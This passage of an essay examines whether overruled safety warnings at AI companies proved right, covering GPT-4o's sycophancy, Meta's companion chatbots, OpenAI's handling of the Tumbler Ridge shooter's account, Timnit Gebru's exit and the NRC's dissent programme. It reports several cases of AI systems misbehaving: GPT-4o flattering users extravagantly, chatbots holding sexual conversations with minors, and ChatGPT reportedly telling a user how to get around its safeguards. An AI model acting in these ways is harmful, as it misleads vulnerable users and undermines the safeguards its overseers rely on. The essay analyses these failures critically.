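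In November 2025 a member of the team that ran the hands-on checks told The New York Times that the new version had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people extravagantly, which is close to a definition of sycophancy. If the recollection is accurate, the managers set aside a fairly specific warning, and OpenAI's own account understates it. But the team member was speaking seven months after the failure, and memory is unreliable about how specific an earlier warning was. The testers' notes from April would show which account is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

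### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality. It said it could do so based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, let some volunteers try updates early, and tell users about even small changes and their known limitations.

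Outsiders can confirm only some of this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. It also reported that sycophancy remained a problem across the industry and that subtler forms might be harder to detect.

The promise to measure sycophancy has the clearest evidence behind it. The safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included a sycophancy test. The main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so the result shows that the company was measuring sycophancy but doesn't prove that users were getting franker answers.

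OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also fits its promise to block launches over bad behaviour, but in that case managers had poor test results that supported caution. The harder part of the promise was to stop a launch when the measurements looked good and only the testers were worried, and no public case shows OpenAI doing that.

### The trouble with exact warnings, and with vague ones

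An exact warning like Miller's email is valuable afterwards because anyone can compare it with the crash and see which parts came true. But people usually need a lot of evidence to write one. Miller could cite a month of damaged cars and a near-crash because Uber had already been testing on public roads. At OpenAI, the testers had only conversations with a model that few people had used. If they had waited until they could describe the fault exactly, the update would have gone out in the meantime.

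An exact warning can also be too narrow. If an engineer had reported only that the software didn't use an object's earlier positions, Uber might have fixed that fault and kept sending Vasquez out alone. Miller's broader complaint about inattentive operators covered many possible crashes, including ones caused by software faults that nobody had found. His broadest remark, about the need for a safety culture, covered nearly all possible crashes, but it was too general for any single crash to show whether he was right.

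Exact technical warnings may also be rare in stories of vindication because engineers tend to act on them. Someone who can describe a software fault precisely can often fix it, or ask a colleague to, without involving an executive. Uber changed its software to address each fault that the investigators described. If someone had noticed those faults before the crash, engineers might have treated them as ordinary bugs.

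Managers find it hard to weigh a vague warning against a number. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Whether it is irresponsible to put a feeling ahead of a measurement depends on what the measurement could have detected.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers complain about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will complain about 24, six of them faulty, so an update they complain about has a 25% chance of being faulty. Suppose the company also runs an A/B test that 90% of sound updates pass, but only 20% of faulty ones. If an update passes despite the testers' complaint, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 7%, and a manager could sensibly launch it.

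But if the fault is flattery, users may like the faulty version as much as the sound one, or more. When faulty updates pass as often as sound ones, the company learns nothing from a pass, and the chance of a fault stays at 25%. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it partly by measuring that approval, so the favourable result shouldn't have reassured anyone worried about sycophancy. The testers' unease was stronger evidence because they were judging the model in a different way.

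A 25% chance of a fault may not justify cancelling an update, but it could easily justify a short delay. With the same invented figures, a company that investigated every complaint for a week would delay 24 updates out of 100, and 18 of those delays would prove unnecessary. It would also miss the four faulty updates that nobody complained about. The unnecessary delays seem acceptable for a product that about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so few customers would have noticed a week's delay.

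The delay would help only if somebody used it to find out why the testers were uneasy. A manager could ask them which conversations had bothered them, collect similar conversations and show these to colleagues who hadn't heard the complaint. At OpenAI, a colleague might have read an answer praising a hopeless business plan and recognised the fault within an hour. The testers could then have sent managers a warning nearly as exact as Miller's before the launch.

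## Was the objection overruled, or weighed and outvoted?

Anyone can now read much of what Robbie Miller warned Uber about, but outsiders don't know what the seven recipients made of it.

A warning counts as overruled whether the person in charge dismissed it in a minute or studied it for a month before rejecting it, though most people would blame the hasty manager far more. When a group decides, the objector may have lost the argument to colleagues who had the same facts and read them differently. An outsider needs a record of the decision and the reasons to know which of these happened. Companies rarely publish one, so the public usually has to rely on fragments from court filings, leaks, anonymous interviews and published emails.

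### Meta and the "Mark decision"

Meta released AI companion chatbots in early 2024. Some of its safety staff objected that the company was building them for romantic and sexual conversation. Their messages became public on 26 January 2026 through New Mexico attorney general Raúl Torrez's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. He had obtained them through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

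Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) quotes several of the messages. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbots for adults that posed as under-18s. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. In March an employee wrote that staff had also "pushed hard" to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

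Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis and overruled only the staff who wanted parental controls. According to a February message from an employee whose name is blacked out, he believed that adults should not be able to have romances with under-18 characters, and that at least younger teenagers should not have sexually explicit conversations.

A summary of a meeting on 20 February gives some of his reasons. He wanted Meta to emphasise choice and "non-censorship", be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and let adults have "racier" conversations. This is a coherent argument about adults, but it doesn't explain why a parent shouldn't be able to turn off a child's chatbot.

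The filing includes nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. "Mark decision" is one employee's report of what other managers said about him, and a manager who wants to end an argument may be quick to mention the chief executive. Zuckerberg probably did make the decision, but an email from him would be much better evidence. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". His email shows that the concern had reached the top of the company, but not how anyone answered him.

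Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering restrictions on explicit chatbots and on romantic characters under 18. He was right about those restrictions, but somebody had also refused parental controls, as the state said.

It is less clear whether Meta enforced the restrictions. 24tv.ua's *Марк Цукерберг виступав проти захисту дітей у ШІ-чатботах*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting on the filing, cites an April 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation that found the chatbots could hold sexual conversations with minors, or pose as a child in such conversations. Even if Zuckerberg accepted the safety staff's objection in a meeting, engineers still had to build restrictions that worked.

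In January 2026, about a week before the filing appeared in the press, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had better parental controls. Staff had pushed for a way to switch the chatbots off almost two years earlier. Meta's reversal suggests that the request was practical, though by then the company also faced bad publicity and an upcoming trial.

New Mexico won the trial. A jury awarded $375 million, and in August a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge compared Meta's social media platforms to factories. The jury found that Meta had hidden how much its apps harmed mental health, but that finding doesn't settle who refused parental controls for chatbots, or why.

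### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated systems had flagged conversations over several days in which she described gun violence, and about a dozen employees had looked at them. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal report that revealed this, some employees thought the threat might be real and wanted to tell the Canadian police. Others questioned whether the case met the company's standard for doing so.

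The standard for calling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI said it had identified no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so the employees who argued against calling the police may have applied the rule correctly. The rule itself is harder to defend. It would suit an emergency operator talking to a man with a gun, but someone reading a stranger's messages can seldom tell when that person will act.

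OpenAI did have a serious argument for setting a high threshold for referring users to the police. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) reports the company's view that overly broad referrals could cause distress and invade users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop discussing them, even with a program that would direct them to help, if they expect the police to arrive. Broad referrals could also send police to people who are writing thrillers.

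The company had argued about this internally in the summer of 2025. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays the Journal's account of a meeting where staff from several departments reviewed about 10 cases to decide on criteria. Investigators wanted to refer users far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team, reportedly echoing Sam Altman's views, argued for more privacy. OpenAI had reported one of the users, a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

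It did not report a teenager in Texas who had spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. As far as employees know, he hasn't hurt anyone. His conversations sound at least as alarming as what is publicly known about Van Rootselaar's. If he had attacked his school and Van Rootselaar had hurt no one, the decision not to report him would be the famous one.

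### Who decided about Van Rootselaar?

According to Fortune (2026), the dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to. According to The Decoder, some of them urged senior management to contact the police, and OpenAI decided not to act. If Fortune's wording is right, colleagues outvoted those who wanted to contact the police, but if management made the decision, it overruled them. Both outlets were summarising the Journal, so their accounts may differ only in phrasing.

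The lawsuits make a stronger claim. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing victims and their families, says that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat and that the company's leaders overruled it. In September the firm filed 30 more complaints. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The complaints allege this "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but can't yet prove it.

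Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. If he is right, somebody in his part of the company probably made the decision, but he did not say who.

British Columbia has also sued. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that every claim about who overruled whom is still an untested allegation, and that the province plans to amend its complaint once it has the chat logs.

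On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered those logs made public, with limited redactions. OpenAI had argued for secrecy by citing provincial privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on electronic communications, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The logs should show how specific Van Rootselaar's messages were. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a magazine report that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards. If that happened before the ban, the reviewers may have seen it.

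But the logs won't contain what the dozen employees wrote to one another. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over records about its policies and practices as well as Van Rootselaar's conversations, and the company is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns. That history might have led them to take a report from OpenAI very seriously, or they might have made one more visit with the same result.

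### What OpenAI changed after the shooting

Later that February OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that if it found the account today, it would report it. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes the new procedure, in which mental health and behavioural specialists help with difficult cases and a user can meet the reporting criteria without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and, because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return.

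The official wording hardly changed. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, OpenAI still promised to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk". The change was in what staff would count as such a risk, and an outsider who compared only the published policies could easily miss it.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. If the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year is correct, OpenAI was reporting people at least 26 times as often as before. The investigators who wanted more referrals in 2025 seem to have got their way after the shooting. We can't tell from the total how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many had a frightening and pointless visit from the police. OpenAI plans to publish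 more data and some anonymised examples in early 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

### A week to test GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o's safety testing rests mostly on what unnamed people told reporters. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024. That July The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet it. The tests were meant to show whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one person said.

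OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that assessed catastrophic risks, also speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the tests took one week and that this was enough. This person admitted that it wasn't the best way to do it and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

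Everyone therefore agreed that the schedule was tight, but they disagreed about whether a week was enough. None of the Post's sources described asking for a later launch and being refused. Staff may never ask for a delay if the invitations have already gone out. In that case nobody overruled a warning, though the deadline may have had much the same effect as overruling one.

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal, also relying on unnamed people, reported that the safety staff had nine days and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But in the safety report it published in August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", which its rules permitted, and the other three risks as low. The Journal's sources may have been describing an earlier analysis, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The results that managers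 had the day before the launch could settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

The complaint about rushed testing later became part of a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His family claims that competitive pressure led OpenAI to rush GPT-4o's release, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025). Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* presents the earlier report of rushed testing as apparent support for this claim. But the family sued more than a year after the Post's article, and their lawyers may have taken the allegation from it, in which case the lawsuit and the article count as one piece of evidence.

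It is also doubtful that another week of those tests would have helped Adam. Staff were looking for catastrophic risks, and such tests would probably not have shown how the model behaved over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. The family's most serious allegation is that OpenAI later, in February 2025, removed suicide prevention from its list of disallowed content and merely told the model to "take care in risky situations". By their count, Adam's daily chats rose from dozens in January to 300 in April. In its reply, OpenAI said that teenagers' wellbeing was a top priority and listed its safeguards, but did not address how it had tested GPT-4o.

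### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google produced far more named, written evidence, but the two sides still disagree about whether she resigned.

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper reviewed the risks of training ever larger models on text from the internet. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

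Gebru answered with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She said she would work out a date to leave if Google refused. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about how the company had treated her and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. On 2 December Kacholia told her that Google was accepting her resignation immediately, citing her email to the group as the reason for not waiting.

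Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had decided to resign. Gebru says Google fired her. Google was entitled to refuse her conditions, but calling her departure a resignation is generous to the company, because it chose the date she left.

Dean also explained the objection to the paper, saying that the authors had given Google a day's notice when it required two weeks, and that they had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. The reasons are better documented here than for Meta's parental controls, because a named executive gave specific ones in writing within days.

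The stated reasons may not have been the only ones. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. A manager had told researchers working on a different paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

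Google has never published the reviewers' comments, which Gebru had asked to see. They would show whether the reviewers were worried about missing citations or about Google's reputation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to review her departure. In February 2021 the company changed some of its procedures without publishing the review's findings. That month it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

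The paper contained no request that Google cancel a product. Google overruled Gebru's objection to withdrawing the paper. The paper was still published in March 2021, with Gebru listed under her own name and Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute made it much more famous than most conference papers.

### What happened to the paper's warnings

Later evidence strongly supports the paper's warning that companies were collecting more training data than anyone could check. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to images that developers had used to train image generators. He found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The paper was mainly about text, but it described the same problem.

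The authors also warned that models would absorb prejudice from this data. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in Nature that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. Training with human feedback had improved what the models openly said about Black people but hadn't removed this hidden bias. Dean was right that researchers were working on the problem, but four years later they hadn't solved it.

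The paper's best-known environmental figure, a cited estimate that one training project, including a search for the best design, would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, now looks far too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, put the real figure at about 3.2 tonnes, because Google had used more efficient equipment and a search that needed much less computation than the estimate assumed. That supports Dean's complaint about efficiency, but Gebru and her co-authors couldn't have cited the correction, which appeared after their paper. The broader concern about energy looks sounder. Google's emissions in 2023 were 48% higher than in 2019, and the company named data centres as a main cause.

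Another warning was that people would read meaning into fluent text. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The next year a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

The paper's title comes from its claim that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. This claim is still disputed, and the evidence has become less favourable to it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, its predicted moves changed to match. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad,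 which is hard to explain as haphazard stitching. Bender can still reply that meaning requires an intention to communicate, which no test of mathematics can detect.

### What each kind of record leaves out

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over messages that, unlike press statements, were not written for outsiders to read. But usually someone must be harmed before anyone sues, and each side then quotes the documents that help it. Courts also generally let a company keep legal advice confidential. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for users' privacy, so the families may never see the best account of why nobody called the Canadian police. A settlement can end a case before a trial brings out the remaining evidence. Even sworn testimony can be second-hand, as much of Sutskever's deposition was.

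People who leak have usually lost an argument. The colleagues who won have little reason to call a reporter, and managers may be unable to defend a decision without revealing a user's private messages. Reporters must also protect their sources, which often means leaving out details that would show whether a source was present when the decision was made. Reporters who see documents, as with the OpenAI emails about monitoring, may not publish them.

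Companies know far more than any leaker or plaintiff, but they choose what to disclose, and their reports are much more useful for learning what the rule was than who disagreed with it. OpenAI has given its threshold, its reasons and the number of referrals, but it has not said how many of the dozen employees wanted to call the police.

When a warning is a published paper, anyone can read all of it and check each claim against later evidence. The public record of the correspondence around the paper is less complete. Gebru's email to colleagues and Dean's reply became public within days, but the reviewers' comments did not.

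### What a fair record would contain

A useful record of a decision could fit on a page. Suppose 12 employees discuss a user who has been writing about shootings, and five want to call the police while seven do not. The record would include that split, quotes from the messages that worried them, and the name of the manager who decided. It would give her reasons in her own words, perhaps that the user had mentioned no target and that a mistaken visit could do harm. It would also list what would change her mind, such as the user opening a second account, and when she would review the case.

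An investigator could then see whether five people had been outvoted by seven or whether a manager had overruled a majority. If the manager wrote down her reasons that afternoon, nobody could accuse her of inventing them after a shooting.

Such a record has drawbacks. Managers who expect a court to read their reasons may write as little as possible, or settle difficult questions by phone. The record would also contain the private messages of people who never hurt anyone. US air accident investigators handle a similar problem by listening to cockpit recordings and publishing only a transcript of the relevant parts. An outside body could do the same with a company's decisions, but it would need to be independent. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

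The outside body would also need the records of decisions after which nothing happened. The same file should cover OpenAI's refusals to report the Texas teenager and Van Rootselaar, with the reasons staff gave for each decision before they knew what either person would do.

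## How often do overruled warnings prove right?

Nobody appears to have counted how many overruled warnings at AI companies came true. That would require a record of every overruled warning, including those that no harm followed. AI companies don't publish how many safety objections their staff raise, how many they reject, or what happens afterwards.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, lists more than a thousand cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including Elaine Herzberg's death. A researcher could look for a warning like Robbie Miller's before each incident. That would give the share of accidents that somebody had warned about, which can be very different from the base rate, the share of warnings that prove right. If a company has ten accidents and its files contain one warning about each, plus 90 warnings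 that came to nothing, then somebody foresaw every accident but only one warning in ten was right.

Surveys of researchers are even further from a count of overruled warnings. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers about the risks of AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Grace and her colleagues didn't ask whether respondents had requested a change at work and been refused.

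### How publicity distorts the rate

Without a count, people judge from the cases they have heard of. Warnings that come true are more likely to become public, because after an accident reporters and lawyers look for anyone who predicted it. Suppose AI companies overrule 100 warnings and 10 come true. If 80% of those 10 become public, but only 5% of the other 90, the public hears of 8 warnings that were right and, on average, 4.5 that were wrong. About 64% of the warnings the public hears of were then right, compared with 10% of all the overruled warnings.

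The news stories in this example could all be accurate and still give a distorted picture, because some warnings never get a story. The distortion grows quickly as wrong warnings become harder to find.

| Share of wrong warnings that become public | Right warnings the public knows of | Wrong warnings the public knows of | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| 20% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
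| 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | 0.9 | 90% |

The true rate can also be calculated from the public warnings. In the example, 8 of these were right and 4.5 were wrong, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. A warning that came true was 16 times as likely to become public as one that didn't, so dividing the odds by 16 gives 1 to 9, or the true rate of 10%. Nobody can do this for real AI companies, because nobody knows how much more likely their correct warnings are to become public.

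The share of overruled warnings that prove right depends on how well managers choose which to heed, as well as on how well staff judge danger. Suppose staff raise 200 warnings, of which 40 are sound, and managers heed 100, including 30 of the sound ones. Staff were right 20% of the time, but only 10% of the overruled warnings were sound, because managers had already heeded most of the sound ones. A low rate could therefore mean that managers are good at recognising sound warnings or that staff raise many unsound ones.

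### When to heed a warning that is probably wrong

A manager who learned that 90% of overruled warnings come to nothing might decide to ignore them all. This would be a mistake if the possible harm were large enough. It is worth heeding a warning when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the warning is right, r is the share of the harm that the requested change would prevent, L is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of heeding the warning. This is Judge Hand's rule for negligence with r added, because precautions seldom work perfectly. If p is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the harm must be more than 20 times the cost to justify heeding the warning.

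Suppose a company receives 100 such warnings, each describing an accident that would do $100 million of harm. Heeding each warning costs $2 million, or $200 million for all of them. Ten of the warnings are right, and heeding them averts half of the $1 billion of harm they describe, or $500 million. Although the other 90 changes were unnecessary, the world is $300 million better off. The managers may not see it that way, because they will remember the 90 false alarms, while the averted accidents fall in the cell of the four-cell table where nothing happens.

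The 10% is only a starting point for p. A manager should raise it for a warning as detailed as Miller's email and lower it for one based on a misunderstanding.

The rule can also produce absurd results when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. If a life is worth $10 million, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would be an expected loss of $80 billion. A manager who followed the rule literally would have to stop work for anybody with a frightening enough story. With a harm that large, the argument is nearly always about p and r. A sensible manager would ask what evidence supports the one in a million, and whether stopping would reduce the danger or just move it to a competitor. The absurd results aren't a reason to dismiss all warnings about extinction, since people such as Evan Hubinger put the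 chance far higher than one in a million.

Organizations can often make a warning less disruptive to act on instead of arguing about how likely it is to be right. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single national project to build AGI. She suggests that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run immediately, but that longer pauses should need approval from increasingly senior people. An hour's halt would delay the project so little that a warning with a 1% chance of being right could justify it, and staff could use the hour to find out whether the chance is closer to 1% or 50%.

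### The nuclear regulator's programme

The best available comparison is with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors. It created its Differing Professional Opinions programme in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a study of dissent channels at six federal agencies, describes how the programme works.

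An employee or contractor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an established position submits a written objection, normally after trying to settle the matter informally. A panel of at least three people reviews it. They should know the subject and, where possible, work outside the chain of command of everyone involved. The dissenter is encouraged to suggest panel members, and one should come from that list. The panel gets everyone to agree on a summary of the issues, then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report. A senior official decides the case and explains the decision in a memo. Employees can appeal to the executive director for operations. A dissenter who is afraid of being identified can act through a surrogate. When the case is over, the dissenter can ask the NRC to publish the file.

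Since 2006 a separate procedure, the Non-Concurrence Process, has dealt with objections to decisions that are still in draft.

Few people use the main programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004. It had decided 24 of them, and one filer had withdrawn. Over the same period, the agency made hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now use the two procedures a combined total of about ten times a year or less.

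### How many dissents changed a decision?

The NRC does not seem to have published a total. The closest figures are in its *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), which reviewed all 47 cases that staff had filed since 1994, 39 of them under an informal first stage that the agency later dropped. The review was meant to identify people who deserved recognition. It recommended awards for two filers whose objections had changed and improved decisions, and letters of commendation for five more. Another six had already received enough recognition.

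Two out of 47 is 4%. That is a minimum, because the reviewers were choosing people to reward and may have had no reason to mention every changed decision. If all 13 filers who deserved recognition had changed a decision, the figure would be 28%, but some may have made a useful argument without changing the decision.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach write that policy changes and clarifications are "not uncommon results". In 2019, for example, the NRC rejected an employee's objection about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies after he appealed. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies, outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a case.

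People who have used the programme disagree about how well it works. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2000), in *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, interviewed 27 staff with experience of it. Only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, and 11 of the 21 who offered an opinion considered the programme ineffective. The results were much better in 2014, when seven of nine filers said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC had surveyed only filers who still worked there, which excluded anyone who had left in frustration.

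The inspector general's auditors also found that the agency had no accurate list of its formal cases. Harrison (2018) interviewed people for an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, and reports wide agreement that the number of filings doesn't measure how well the programme works, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Interviewees also agreed that the NRC would keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because staff should be able to have their views answered formally. This is a reasonable basis for a dissent channel, but it gives little incentive to count changed decisions.

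### Being right and getting a decision changed

Even a full count of changed decisions would not show how many warnings proved right. At the Palo Verde power station in Arizona, one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of action. Its owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC approved both requests.

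Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at Palo Verde, filed two formal objections in 2017. *NRC’s Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists the review panel's 18 observations. The owner's risk assessment had assumed that no other safety equipment would fail while the generator was broken. Under the NRC's own guidance, staff were not even to consider requests for more than 14 days, and the agency had refused a very similar request from another plant. A majority of the panel nevertheless concluded that the approvals were justified, and the decision stood.

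Lochbaum, a critic of the NRC who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the panel showed that Pruett was right, but the majority may have thought that the staff had explained a sound decision badly. The reactor ran for the next two months without an accident, but the panel's observations are much better evidence about Pruett's objection. Even if the missing generator had raised the chance of a disaster from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, there would almost certainly have been no disaster.

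Some filings aren't safety warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an NRC employee who argued that inspectors at the Cooper nuclear plant had cited its owner for five violations of requirements that didn't exist. The employee wanted less enforcement, much as Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas wanted less caution at Google. Anyone using the programme to estimate how often safety warnings are right would first have to remove cases like this.

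### Would the same programme work at an AI company?

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the NRC's procedure as a model for her imagined AGI project. She prefers channels that must resolve a disagreement to those that only report it to leaders, because the most important objections would probably be technical. Internal auditors could sit on the panels.

An AI company would find the NRC's process for handling objections harder to copy than a government project might. The NRC doesn't sell electricity, so its officials lose no revenue when they uphold an objection, but an OpenAI executive who upheld one might have to give up a launch. NRC panels can also compare a decision with detailed written guidance, as the Palo Verde panel did. A panel judging the testers' unease about GPT-4o in April 2025 would have had little to compare it with, because OpenAI didn't yet require a test for sycophancy.

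The NRC has also been slow. It aimed to decide a formal objection within 135 business days, more than six months, and often took longer. By comparison, OpenAI's disputed tests of GPT-4o in 2024 took about a week. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days. It now decides how much work to put into each objection by first ranking its importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and frees the reviewers from their other duties. Two trials of the faster approach, both on draft decisions, took an average of 7.5 days.

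Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues were not very important to safety and didn't deserve years of work. In terms of the rule, the agency is estimating L first so it can keep C low when L is small. This makes sense as long as the first estimate is good. If staff rank a serious objection as minor, the short review that follows may not correct the mistake. The risk would be greater at an AI company, because its staff often don't know what a new model can do.

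Fear of using the programme also distorts its figures. In the NRC's 2014 account, 18% of employees worried that filing an objection could affect their careers, and another 46% weren't sure. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach cite a 2016 survey in which every filer who replied reported some bad consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. One employee told the inspector general's auditors that he had never submitted an objection because his supervisor refused him time to write it. If people at a public agency with a 20-year-old dissent programme could be stopped from objecting this easily, the number of formal objections at an AI company would be a poor guide to how many people were worried.

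### GPT-2 and the dispute over its lesson

A few well-known warnings about AI seem to have been wrong or remain disputed. The oldest came from OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a program that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recounts that many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

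This warning was heeded, so it can't count as an overruled warning that proved wrong. It is still useful, because people can usually only guess what would have happened without a precaution, and here OpenAI later dropped the precaution. It released the full GPT-2 for anyone to download, and no great wave of abuse followed, so the fear that this particular model would be dangerous looks mistaken. Later chatbots did make fake text easy to produce in large quantities, but they were far more capable than GPT-2, so their misuse doesn't show that the warning about GPT-2 was right.

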